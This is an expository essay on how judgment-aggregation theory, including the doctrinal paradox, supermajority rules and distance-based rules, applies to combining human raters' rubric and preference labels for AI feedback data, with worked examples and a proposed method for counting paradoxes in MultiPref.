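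Personal weights cause a subtler problem. Suppose rater 1 weights the criteria equally, rater 2 puts 0.8 on safety and rater 3 puts 0.8 on accuracy. Raters 2 and 3 each find a fault in what they care about most, so they score the reply 0.2, and the three scores average 0.47. If the developer averages the marks and the weights separately, she gets 2/3 again. The gap between the two results is the sum, over the criteria, of the covariance between weights and marks. It disappears if raters who care more about a criterion are no harsher on it than the others, which seems unlikely when they are experts in different things.

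Skipped questions have a similar effect. Suppose rater 1 answers yes on both accuracy and safety, while the other two raters answer no on accuracy and skip safety. Averaging each rater's answers first gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, which average to 1/3. Averaging each criterion first gives 1/3 for accuracy and 1 for safety, which average to 2/3.

The drawback of the weighted sum is that merits offset faults. If ten criteria have equal weight, a reply that meets nine and fails the tenth by including a dangerous instruction scores 0.9. A developer who adds a veto to prevent this has to decide again whether to apply it to each rater's sheet or to the group's averages.

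### Requiring more than a majority

List proved that a group never contradicts itself if it accepts a proposition only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do, where *k* is the number of questions. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject each proposition the group accepts, and the group accepts at most *k* propositions. The members who reject at least one of them therefore make up less than the whole group, even if no two reject the same one. So at least one member accepts everything the group accepts, and the group's answers are consistent because hers are.

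The fever guide has three questions, so a label needs support from more than two-thirds of the raters. "Accurate", "safe" and "unacceptable" each have exactly two-thirds, so the reply gets no labels. With three raters, a label would need unanimous support.

The formula is stricter than necessary for many forms, because the same argument works if *k* is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. Thirty unrelated labels then need only a majority, not 29 votes in 30. This change does not lower the threshold for a rubric with ten criteria that must all pass, where *k* is 11 either way, so panels of up to eleven raters still have to be unanimous.

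Judgments that each win a supermajority can also together imply a verdict that most raters reject. Suppose four of ten raters accept a reply on both criteria, three only on accuracy and three only on safety. "Accurate" and "safe" get seven votes each, which meets the threshold, but "acceptable" gets four and "unacceptable" six, so the verdict stays open. If the developer uses the guide to settle it, she labels the reply acceptable. List and Pettit point out that this keeps the labels consistent but gives up systematicity.

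Supermajority rules relax completeness, but List and Pettit doubt that many groups can do without it. A group that acts only when its members largely agree would be in "a state of suspended animation". Developers have more freedom than courts because they can leave a reply out of the training data and use another. Discarding items on which raters disagree works like a supermajority rule, and its main danger lies in which replies it removes.

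Suppose three raters are each right about each criterion 70% of the time, with independent errors, and the developer keeps a reply only if all three reach the same verdict. She will keep 25% of the replies that meet both criteria, 50% of those that meet one and 75% of those that meet neither. Of the replies she keeps that meet both criteria, 53% will be labeled "unacceptable", because the raters are more likely to unanimously reject such a reply than to accept it.

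Filtering on the criteria works better here. If she keeps a reply only when all three raters agree about accuracy and all three agree about safety, she keeps 14% of replies. That percentage is the same for good and bad replies, and both labels are right for 86% of the replies she keeps. Neither filter is appropriate if she wants to measure the disagreement itself, as when raters represent a divided community.

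### Raters on a single scale

Majority voting also gives consistent judgments when the raters can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. List proved this and calls the pattern unidimensional alignment. He and Pettit give a five-person example, which can be adapted to the fever guide as follows.

| | Rater 3 | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 5 | Rater 4 | Majority |
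|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Safe? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Acceptable? | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The raters disagree sharply about what is wrong with the reply, but the majority's answers match rater 2's, because the larger group on any question always includes the rater in the middle of the line. With an even number of raters, majority voting accepts whatever the two middle raters agree on, and only tied questions stay open. List also proved that for profiles like these, majority voting is the only rule that treats all raters alike, treats all propositions alike, and gives consistent answers that are complete except for ties.

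The three raters in the original fever example can't be lined up. Rater 1 would have to stand between the other two to fit the judgments on accuracy and safety, but she is the only one who called the reply acceptable, so she would have a no on each side. If two more raters accepted the reply on both criteria, the majority judgments would be consistent, although the five raters still couldn't be lined up. Alignment is therefore sufficient for consistency but not necessary.

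A panel lines up automatically if its members differ only in how strict they are. Suppose a reply has a small factual error and a more serious safety problem, and each rater applies a single level of tolerance to both. The strictest raters object to both faults, the middle ones only to the safety problem, and the most lenient to neither. The order breaks down when raters specialise, as a doctor and a copy editor do. A developer can therefore reduce contradictions by training raters to agree on which faults are more serious, even if they still disagree about where to draw the line.

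Developers can also try to increase agreement among raters, as OpenAI did when it rejected most candidate raters who disagreed too often with its own researchers. If each rater's chance of recognising that a good reply meets a criterion rises from 70% to 90%, the chance that three raters' majorities contradict each other on that reply falls from 13% to 4%. List and Pettit mention discussion as another way to bring views closer together, but they cite Sunstein's doubts that it does.

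This approach gives up universal domain, so it offers no guarantee when the raters don't converge on a reply. It also makes the labels worse if the raters converge on a mistake.

### Giving one person the final say

Adopting one person's answers gives up anonymity, but that matters little under Coyne's extension model. The aim there is to capture the designers' own judgments, so their gold labels should override the raters' labels.

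List and Pettit suggest a more limited version, in which the authority decides only when the group's judgments conflict. They note that this gives up systematicity as well, since the outcome on one question depends on the answers to the others. They also suggest allowing appeals, much as shareholders can revolt against a company's directors. A developer could similarly let raters challenge a gold label they think is wrong.

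Having an expert settle only the contradictions takes little of the expert's time. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time on each of two independent criteria, and half of all replies meet each one. Their majorities contradict each other on about 6.6% of replies. If an expert who is always right settles those, the share of correct verdicts rises from about 81% to 84%. Checking the same number of replies at random would add only about 1.3 percentage points, so contradictions are a good guide to which replies an expert should check. The gain is still small, because most wrong verdicts come from panels whose majorities are consistent but mistaken.

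### The nearest consistent answers

A distance-based rule looks for the consistent sheet that disagrees least with what the raters said. The simplest version counts the answers on which two sheets differ, known as the Hamming distance, and adds up the differences across the raters. For the fever example, the totals are:

| Possible collective sheet | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
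| Accurate, safe, acceptable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accurate, unsafe, unacceptable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Inaccurate, safe, unacceptable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Inaccurate, unsafe, unacceptable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three sheets tie, and their verdicts differ. With three raters and two criteria, this is the only way the majorities can contradict each other. Whenever they do, the rule produces a tie and the tie-breaker decides the verdict.

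The rule can give larger panels a definite answer. When every criterion must pass, it reverses the narrowest of the conflicting majorities. The earlier panel of 21 raters voted 19 to 2 for "accurate", 11 to 10 for "safe" and 12 to 9 for "unacceptable". The vote on safety was the closest, so the rule labels the reply accurate, unsafe and unacceptable. This gives up independence, because the label for safety depends on how close the other votes were. When the majorities don't conflict, the rule adopts them.

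Overruling the narrowest majority can give the wrong result, though it seems fair. Suppose a very large pool judges a good reply on two criteria, and each member accepts each criterion with the same probability, independently. The rule passes the reply only if that probability is above about 62%, whereas voting on the criteria alone passes it above 50%. Between those figures, the rule marks one criterion as failed.

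The result also depends on how one measures distance. Slavkovik describes the geodesic distance, which counts steps between neighbouring sheets. Two sheets are neighbours if no other consistent sheet keeps all the answers they share. Moving from "accurate, safe, acceptable" to "accurate, unsafe, unacceptable" is one step, although two answers change, because the verdict must change when safety does. By this measure, the fever totals are 2, 3, 3 and 4 in the table's order, so the reply passes.

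She also describes reversal scoring, which gives each of a rater's answers one point for every answer the rater would have to change to reverse it. A sheet's score is the sum of the points for the answers it shares with the raters, and the highest score wins. The four sheets score 8, 9, 9 and 8. The two sheets tied at 9 both mark the reply unacceptable, but they differ on which criterion it failed. So three reasonable measures give three different results for the same sheets: no verdict, "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

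Camps and colleagues revise the shares on the principle that if some propositions together imply another, the group must believe the implied one at least as strongly as the weakest of them. In the fever example, "accurate" and "safe" both have 2/3, so "acceptable" rises from 1/3 to 2/3. "Unacceptable" and "accurate" also have 2/3 and together imply "unsafe", so "unsafe" rises to 2/3, as does "inaccurate". Every proposition then has the same share as its negation, so the method leaves all three questions undecided. For the panel of 21, it gives "accurate, unsafe, unacceptable", the same as the Hamming rule. The method always agrees with the majority when the majority is consistent, and extra support for a proposition never counts against it.

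All these rules let large groups of raters outweigh small ones. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies rules that don't. One minimises the number of answers on which the result differs from the rater who disagrees with it most. If 99 raters accept a reply on both criteria and one rejects it on both, this rule labels the reply unacceptable and fails it on one of the two criteria, because that result differs from the dissenter on one answer and from everyone else on two. Another rule minimises the gap between the most and least satisfied raters. Suppose rater A finds a reply accurate and safe, and rater B finds it inaccurate but safe. The rule labels it accurate, unsafe and unacceptable, which differs from each rater on two answers, even though both raters agreed that the reply was safe.

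These results are absurd if the raters are judging facts. Botan and colleagues motivate their rules with cases such as choosing paintings for a shared office or toys for a kindergarten, where nobody is mistaken and the aim is to avoid making anyone miserable. A developer might have the same aim when choosing a chatbot's tone. Under these rules, though, raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their judgments, as they can under any rule that satisfies either of Botan and colleagues' two principles.

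The Kemeny rule, which dates from 1959, chooses the ranking that minimises disagreements with the raters' rankings. In the earlier example, three raters ranked the responses A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. The Kemeny rule returns the majority's order, A, B, C, whereas the fitted scores put B on top. In Condorcet's rotated example, the three raters' rankings tie under this rule.

Computing the nearest consistent answers can be slow, while majority voting and premise-based voting need little more than counting. Endriss and colleagues proved that the general problem is harder than the NP-complete problems, assuming that some widely believed conjectures in computer science hold. Thirty unconnected criteria allow more than a billion sheets, too many to compare one by one for every reply. But if the verdict requires all of them to pass, the developer only needs to find the narrowest majority.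 Long lists of interlocking principles are harder, and for these Endriss and colleagues translate the problem into an integer program that standard software can attempt.

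## What real feedback data supplies to the theory

The theorems, and the procedures that avoid them, assume that every rater has answered every question without contradicting herself. Feedback datasets seldom meet these conditions. An item may have one rater or five, the raters change from item to item, and different people may supply the reasons and the verdict. A trained model then predicts the answers that nobody gave.

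### How many raters see each item

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between two responses, has four raters per comparison, which is a lot for the field. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on it using only one of the four labels, chosen at random, to imitate typical RLHF data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) mentions a preference dataset in which a single person labeled most comparisons.

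Even in MultiPref, each of the 227 raters saw on average less than 2% of the comparisons. A developer can take a majority on each comparison but can rarely find two comparisons that the same four people judged.

Some datasets also remove disagreement before training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five preference scores per sample, averaged the three that agreed most and rounded the result. Suppose five raters give −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2, where negative scores favour response A. The average of all five rounds to zero, a tie, but the three closest scores average 1.67, so the label is a clear preference for B. Samples were discarded if their three closest scores spanned more than two points. This removes many of the profiles that matter for judgment aggregation, because majorities can contradict each other only when raters disagree. Such disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences*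 (2024) found that raters disagreed about which response was better, by more than slight preferences, in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset of the same kind.

### When nobody has answered every question

If a developer asks one panel whether a response is accurate, a second whether it is safe and a third whether it is acceptable, no rater answers all three questions. List and Pettit's theorem therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes that each person judges every proposition. The three panels' labels can still contradict each other under the rating guide.

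Suppose 60% of the raters in a pool accept a response on both criteria and the other 40% reject it on both. If the same three raters answer all three questions, their majorities never conflict, because no rater accepts one criterion and rejects the other. If the developer draws a new panel of three for each question, each panel's majority says yes with probability 0.648, independently of the others, so the majorities can conflict.

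| Labels | Same three raters throughout | Separate panel for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, safe, unacceptable | 0% | 15% |
| Acceptable, but inaccurate or unsafe | 0% | 38% |

More than half of the label sets violate the guide. These contradictions arise because three samples from a divided pool gave different results, not because of a voting paradox.

Two signs help to tell the causes apart. The first is how often the contradiction in the second row occurs. An odd panel of consistent raters who answer everything can never produce it, because a majority for "acceptable" implies a majority for each criterion. If it is common, the developer has either mixed her panels or hired raters who ignore the guide. The second sign is whether contradictions become rarer as the panels grow. In this example, their share falls from 52% to about 6% with 101 raters per panel. But in a pool where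 65% call the response accurate, 65% call it safe and only 42% would call it acceptable, separate panels of 101 contradict each other about 94% of the time. The pool's own majorities conflict, so the contradiction would appear even if everybody answered everything.

So the theory still applies, but to the judgments the whole pool would give if asked. Separate panels can estimate the share of the pool that would answer yes to each question, but they don't show how any one person would answer all the questions. Without that information, a developer can't tell whether a contradiction is a real paradox.

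If a researcher trains one model on the accuracy labels and another on the verdicts, their predictions may conflict on a response that no rater has seen. The cause may be the rater pool, the samples of raters or prediction error, and she can't tell which from the scores alone. She also needs at least some items on which the same people answered every question.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, measured how much it matters who supplies the reasons. MultiPref's raters judged which response was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, and also which was better overall. The researchers used a rule that picks a winner only if one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, then compared that winner with each rater's overall choice. When they applied the rule to that rater's own answers on the criteria, it got 16 of 2,707 choices wrong,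 or 0.6%. When they used the average answers of the other three raters, it got 780 wrong, or 28.8%. A single other rater's answers produced a similar gap, so averaging does not explain the difference.

Those errors occurred even though the rule was the same and the criteria never conflicted. A developer who buys accuracy labels from one group and verdicts from another should expect many contradictions between the labels and the verdicts that neither group would recognise in its own judgments.

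Models also fill in the rule that connects the criteria to the verdict. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pairs of short replies in which each reply met a criterion that the other missed, without saying how to weigh the criteria. It named a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off it relied on. Six open-weight models named winners in 9% to 81% of such conflicts, even though they were explicitly told not to count criteria. Whenever one of these models picked the same reply in both orders, that reply met more criteria. A developer who does not specify how to weigh the criteria may therefore get a majority vote over them without having chosen one.

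### Consistent on one sheet, unstable across occasions

The theorems assume that each person's answers are consistent at the moment of judging, and the 0.6% figure suggests that they nearly always are. In HUMAINE, another preference dataset with four criteria and an overall winner, the rule's winner differed from the rater's overall choice in 0.9% of cases. Some of this consistency may arise because raters who already like a response mark it up on every criterion.

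Raters do much worse when the same question comes back later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Bijean Ghafouri and colleagues, borrows the idea of a non-attitude from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers, apparently because they had no settled view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for this in feedback data:

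- whether a rater scores the same item alike at different times;
- whether she scores equivalent wordings alike;
- whether her choice survives a change in the order of the options;
- whether her answers to different items about the same value fit together.

Few datasets contain the repeated items these checks need. The researchers used two that do, PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where a hundred people score how harmful prompts are. Both use a scale of about a hundred points. The same person scored similar items at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

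For a stricter test, the researchers took the 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave identical replies to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same greeting in reply to "Hello". The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, because the content offered no basis for a strong view. They classed 14 as preferences made up on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This classification rests on the researchers' own reading, and the 57% applies only to these inconsistent cases, not to PRISM as a whole.

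PluriHarms compared prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Across the three such pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the least consistent raters and recalculated the harm labels, which flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The flips tended towards more harmful labels, because the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency and doesn't average out.

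That may be so, but a simpler explanation is possible. A rater who gives nearly every prompt 95 will always look consistent and strict, whether or not she has thought about any of them. Filtering on consistency would then favour people who use the top of the scale. The study has no independent measure of harm, so it can't show that the filtered labels are better, and it leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model. It does show that almost a fifth of the majorities depended on which raters were counted.

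The theorems apply to whatever answers raters give, even unstable ones, but instability affects how often the paradox arises. If a fifth of the marks on each of two criteria are made by coin toss, a 90% approval rate on each drops to 82%. By the earlier formula, which assumes that raters mark the criteria independently and follow the guide, the chance that three raters' majority judgments contradict each other then rises from 4% to 9%.

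None of the four checks can catch a rater who misunderstands the question in the same way every time, such as one who always reads "helpful" as "comforting".

### Agreement on rubric items

Rubrics should help with that last problem, since a narrow criterion leaves less room for private readings, but the measured agreement is still modest. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took 5,003 human marks on individual criteria from seven public benchmarks and had several models mark the same criteria. For criteria with graded levels, they report quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes near misses less than wide ones. The model columns below average four judges: three large language models and Jev, a cheaper model that returns only probabilities.

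| What was marked | One rater with the other raters | Model with model | Model with human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Chatbot turns (FED) | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED) | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | not available | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
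| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

On every row the models agree with each other more than with people. On four of the six rows with a human figure, a model matches the human label slightly better than a single rater matches the other raters. That comparison slightly favors the models, because their target label averages one more rating than the rater's does. The models also read rubric texts that Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten, while the raters had each benchmark's original instructions.

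On HealthBench, where physicians judged whether a medical reply met each criterion, language models agreed with the physicians' majority on 70% to 80% of the judgments. If a judge is right 77% of the time and its errors on ten criteria are independent, it judges all ten correctly about 7% of the time.

The models also tend to make the same mistakes. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Judges that mark alike seldom produce contradictory majorities, so finding few paradoxes in a panel of models would reflect the models' similarity and would not be evidence that their marks are right.

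In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to improve agreement by rewriting the criteria that a panel of five models disagreed on. On a benchmark of news summaries, the models' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 from 0.577 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, but their agreement with expert raters did not change detectably. On HealthBench, where the models' alpha started at 0.375, rewriting improved neither their agreement with each other nor their agreement with experts.

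In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had more success by deleting criteria that model judges could not apply consistently. Agreement with human labels on one benchmark, JudgmentBench, rose from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. Part of such a gain is almost automatic, because the criteria that were hard to judge are gone. Deleting a criterion also changes the guide, because a response that failed only that criterion now passes.

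Chen and colleagues use a proportion of agreement because an older rule, which keeps a criterion only if all the judges agree on it for every system tested, throws away too much. If each of *K* judges errs with probability ε, independently, a criterion survives the older rule on *M* systems with probability

[(1 − ε)ᴷ + εᴷ]ᴹ

If three judges assess ten systems and each judge is independently right 90% of the time, only about 4% of criteria survive, however useful they are. Judges who share errors would keep more criteria, including some that they all misapply.

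Pan and colleagues found 23 MultiPref comparisons on which all four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, with each response better on some point. They told GPT-6.1-sol to declare no winner in such cases, but it still named one in 16 of 45 valid trials. Each time, its own marks showed no conflict, and its verdict followed from them. The human raters were also consistent with their own marks but disagreed with other people's.

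### Axioms for collective annotation

Computational linguists met these problems earlier, when they began paying large numbers of strangers online to label text. Endriss and Fernández (2013), in *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources*, applied the axioms of social choice theory to this labeling. Their model allows incomplete sheets, in which a rater may choose a category, answer "don't know" or never see the item, and it treats the last two cases as different.

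They then asked which axioms a dataset builder should want. Anonymity is sensible when nothing is known about the raters' skill. Neutrality is optional, because a builder may have good reasons to give some items a default label that only a large majority can change. They reject independence outright. If a rater answers yes to almost everything, her yes on any one item is weak evidence, and we can know this only from her other answers. Removing inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, also breaks independence, because whether a rater's score on one prompt counts then depends on her scores on the others.

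Collective rationality requires the combined labels to be consistent with one another. If raters mark words A and B as synonyms, and B and C as synonyms, neither an individual rater nor the collective result should mark A and C as antonyms. Sometimes the builder doesn't know the constraints, only that careful raters respect them. The only way to be sure of satisfying them is then to adopt one rater's complete set of labels, which requires a rater who has labeled everything.

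Endriss and Fernández tested some of their rules on 800 pairs of sentences, for each of which ten raters had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Of the 164 raters, 124 had labeled 20 pairs each and only one had labeled all 800, so the safe method would have made that person a dictator.

Majority voting with random tie-breaking matched the expert labels on 89.7% of the pairs. Three rules that gave less weight to a rater's habitual answer scored between 90.8% and 91.5%. Another rule settled the most lopsided items first and dropped any rater who disagreed with more than 15 of the settled labels. It scored 92.5%, but dropping raters after a single disagreement lowered its score to 86.6%, worse than majority voting.

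The three bias-correcting rules bring small gains, and much of that may come from how they treat ties. The raters said yes slightly too often, and their votes tied on 65 of the 800 pairs. A plain majority that counts every tie as no scores 91.9%, more than any of the three rules, though a builder wouldn't know in advance which way to break ties.

*Collective Annotation* (Endriss, 2014) showed that any nontrivial rule must pick the category with the most votes if it decides each item separately, treats raters alike and categories alike, and responds positively to extra support. Kruger, Endriss and colleagues report that most scientists who collect labels from crowds use a simple majority. Endriss and Fernández did not test the distance-based rules they had proposed for linked questions, because their sentence pairs had no interesting logical links between them. Their work therefore gives no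 figure for how often linked labels contradict each other.

### How to count paradoxes in a dataset

Nobody seems to have published a count of doctrinal paradoxes in AI feedback. In 2021, Liu and Xia said it was unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice, and the work since then has been mostly theoretical.

Counting doctrinal paradoxes requires a dataset in which several identifiable people each judged both the criteria and the verdict on the same item. MultiPref qualifies. HelpSteer2 nearly does, because three to five people scored each reply on attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and their helpfulness score can serve as the verdict. HUMAINE has criteria and verdicts but omits the raters' identifiers, so nobody can reconstruct a panel from it.

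1. **State the link.** MultiPref's overall question does not follow from the criteria by a fixed formula, so the rule "acceptable if and only if accurate and safe" is not available. The cautious rule that Pan and colleagues used is a reasonable substitute: a response that is better on at least one criterion and worse on none is better overall.
2. **Set aside sheets that break the link.** Pan and colleagues' results suggest that there will be few. Report the number, since a contradiction built on careless sheets is not a paradox.
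3. **Form panels of three.** Each comparison has four raters and so gives four possible panels, or 41,844 in all.
4. **Tabulate whole sheets.** *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) notes that a table of how many people gave each combination of answers is enough to detect the paradox.
5. **Take majorities and test them.** Treat "A is better" and "B is better" as separate propositions on each criterion, so that a rater who sees no difference rejects both. Following Grandi, count a paradox when every sheet respects the link and the majority answers break it.
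6. **Report two rates.** One is the share of all panels. The other is the share of panels whose majorities on the criteria favour one response without conflict, because only those can produce this contradiction.
7. **Repeat with a borrowed verdict.** Take the criteria from three raters and the verdict from the fourth. The difference between the two counts shows how many contradictions separate labeling adds.

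A panel that would count as a paradox looks like this.

| | More helpful | More truthful | More harmless | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | equal | B |
| Rater 2 | B | A | equal | B |
| Rater 3 | A | A | equal | A |
| Majority | A | A | equal | B |

Raters 1 and 2 each base their overall preference on the criterion where B is better, which the link allows. Majority votes on each criterion put A ahead on two and behind on none, yet a majority prefers B overall.

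The panel above has three raters because a panel of four can hide a contradiction. If a fourth rater who favoured A throughout joined, the two raters who prefer B overall would no longer be a strict majority. The overall vote would be tied, so the count would no longer show the contradiction.

The four panels from each comparison share raters, and the 10,461 comparisons come from only 5,323 prompts, so the margin of error should come from resampling prompts. If no prompt produced a paradox, the true rate per prompt could still be as high as about 0.06%.

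Half of MultiPref's raters are experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and half are ordinary crowdworkers, so every panel of three mixes the two. It would be worth counting the panels with two experts separately from those with one. If experts and crowdworkers notice different faults, as the doctor and the copy editor would, their disagreements are the kind that produces contradictions.

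Any figure from this procedure would be a low estimate for strict rubrics. The cautious link applies only when the criteria don't conflict, while a rubric that requires every criterion to pass determines the verdict in every case, so majorities have many more chances to violate it.
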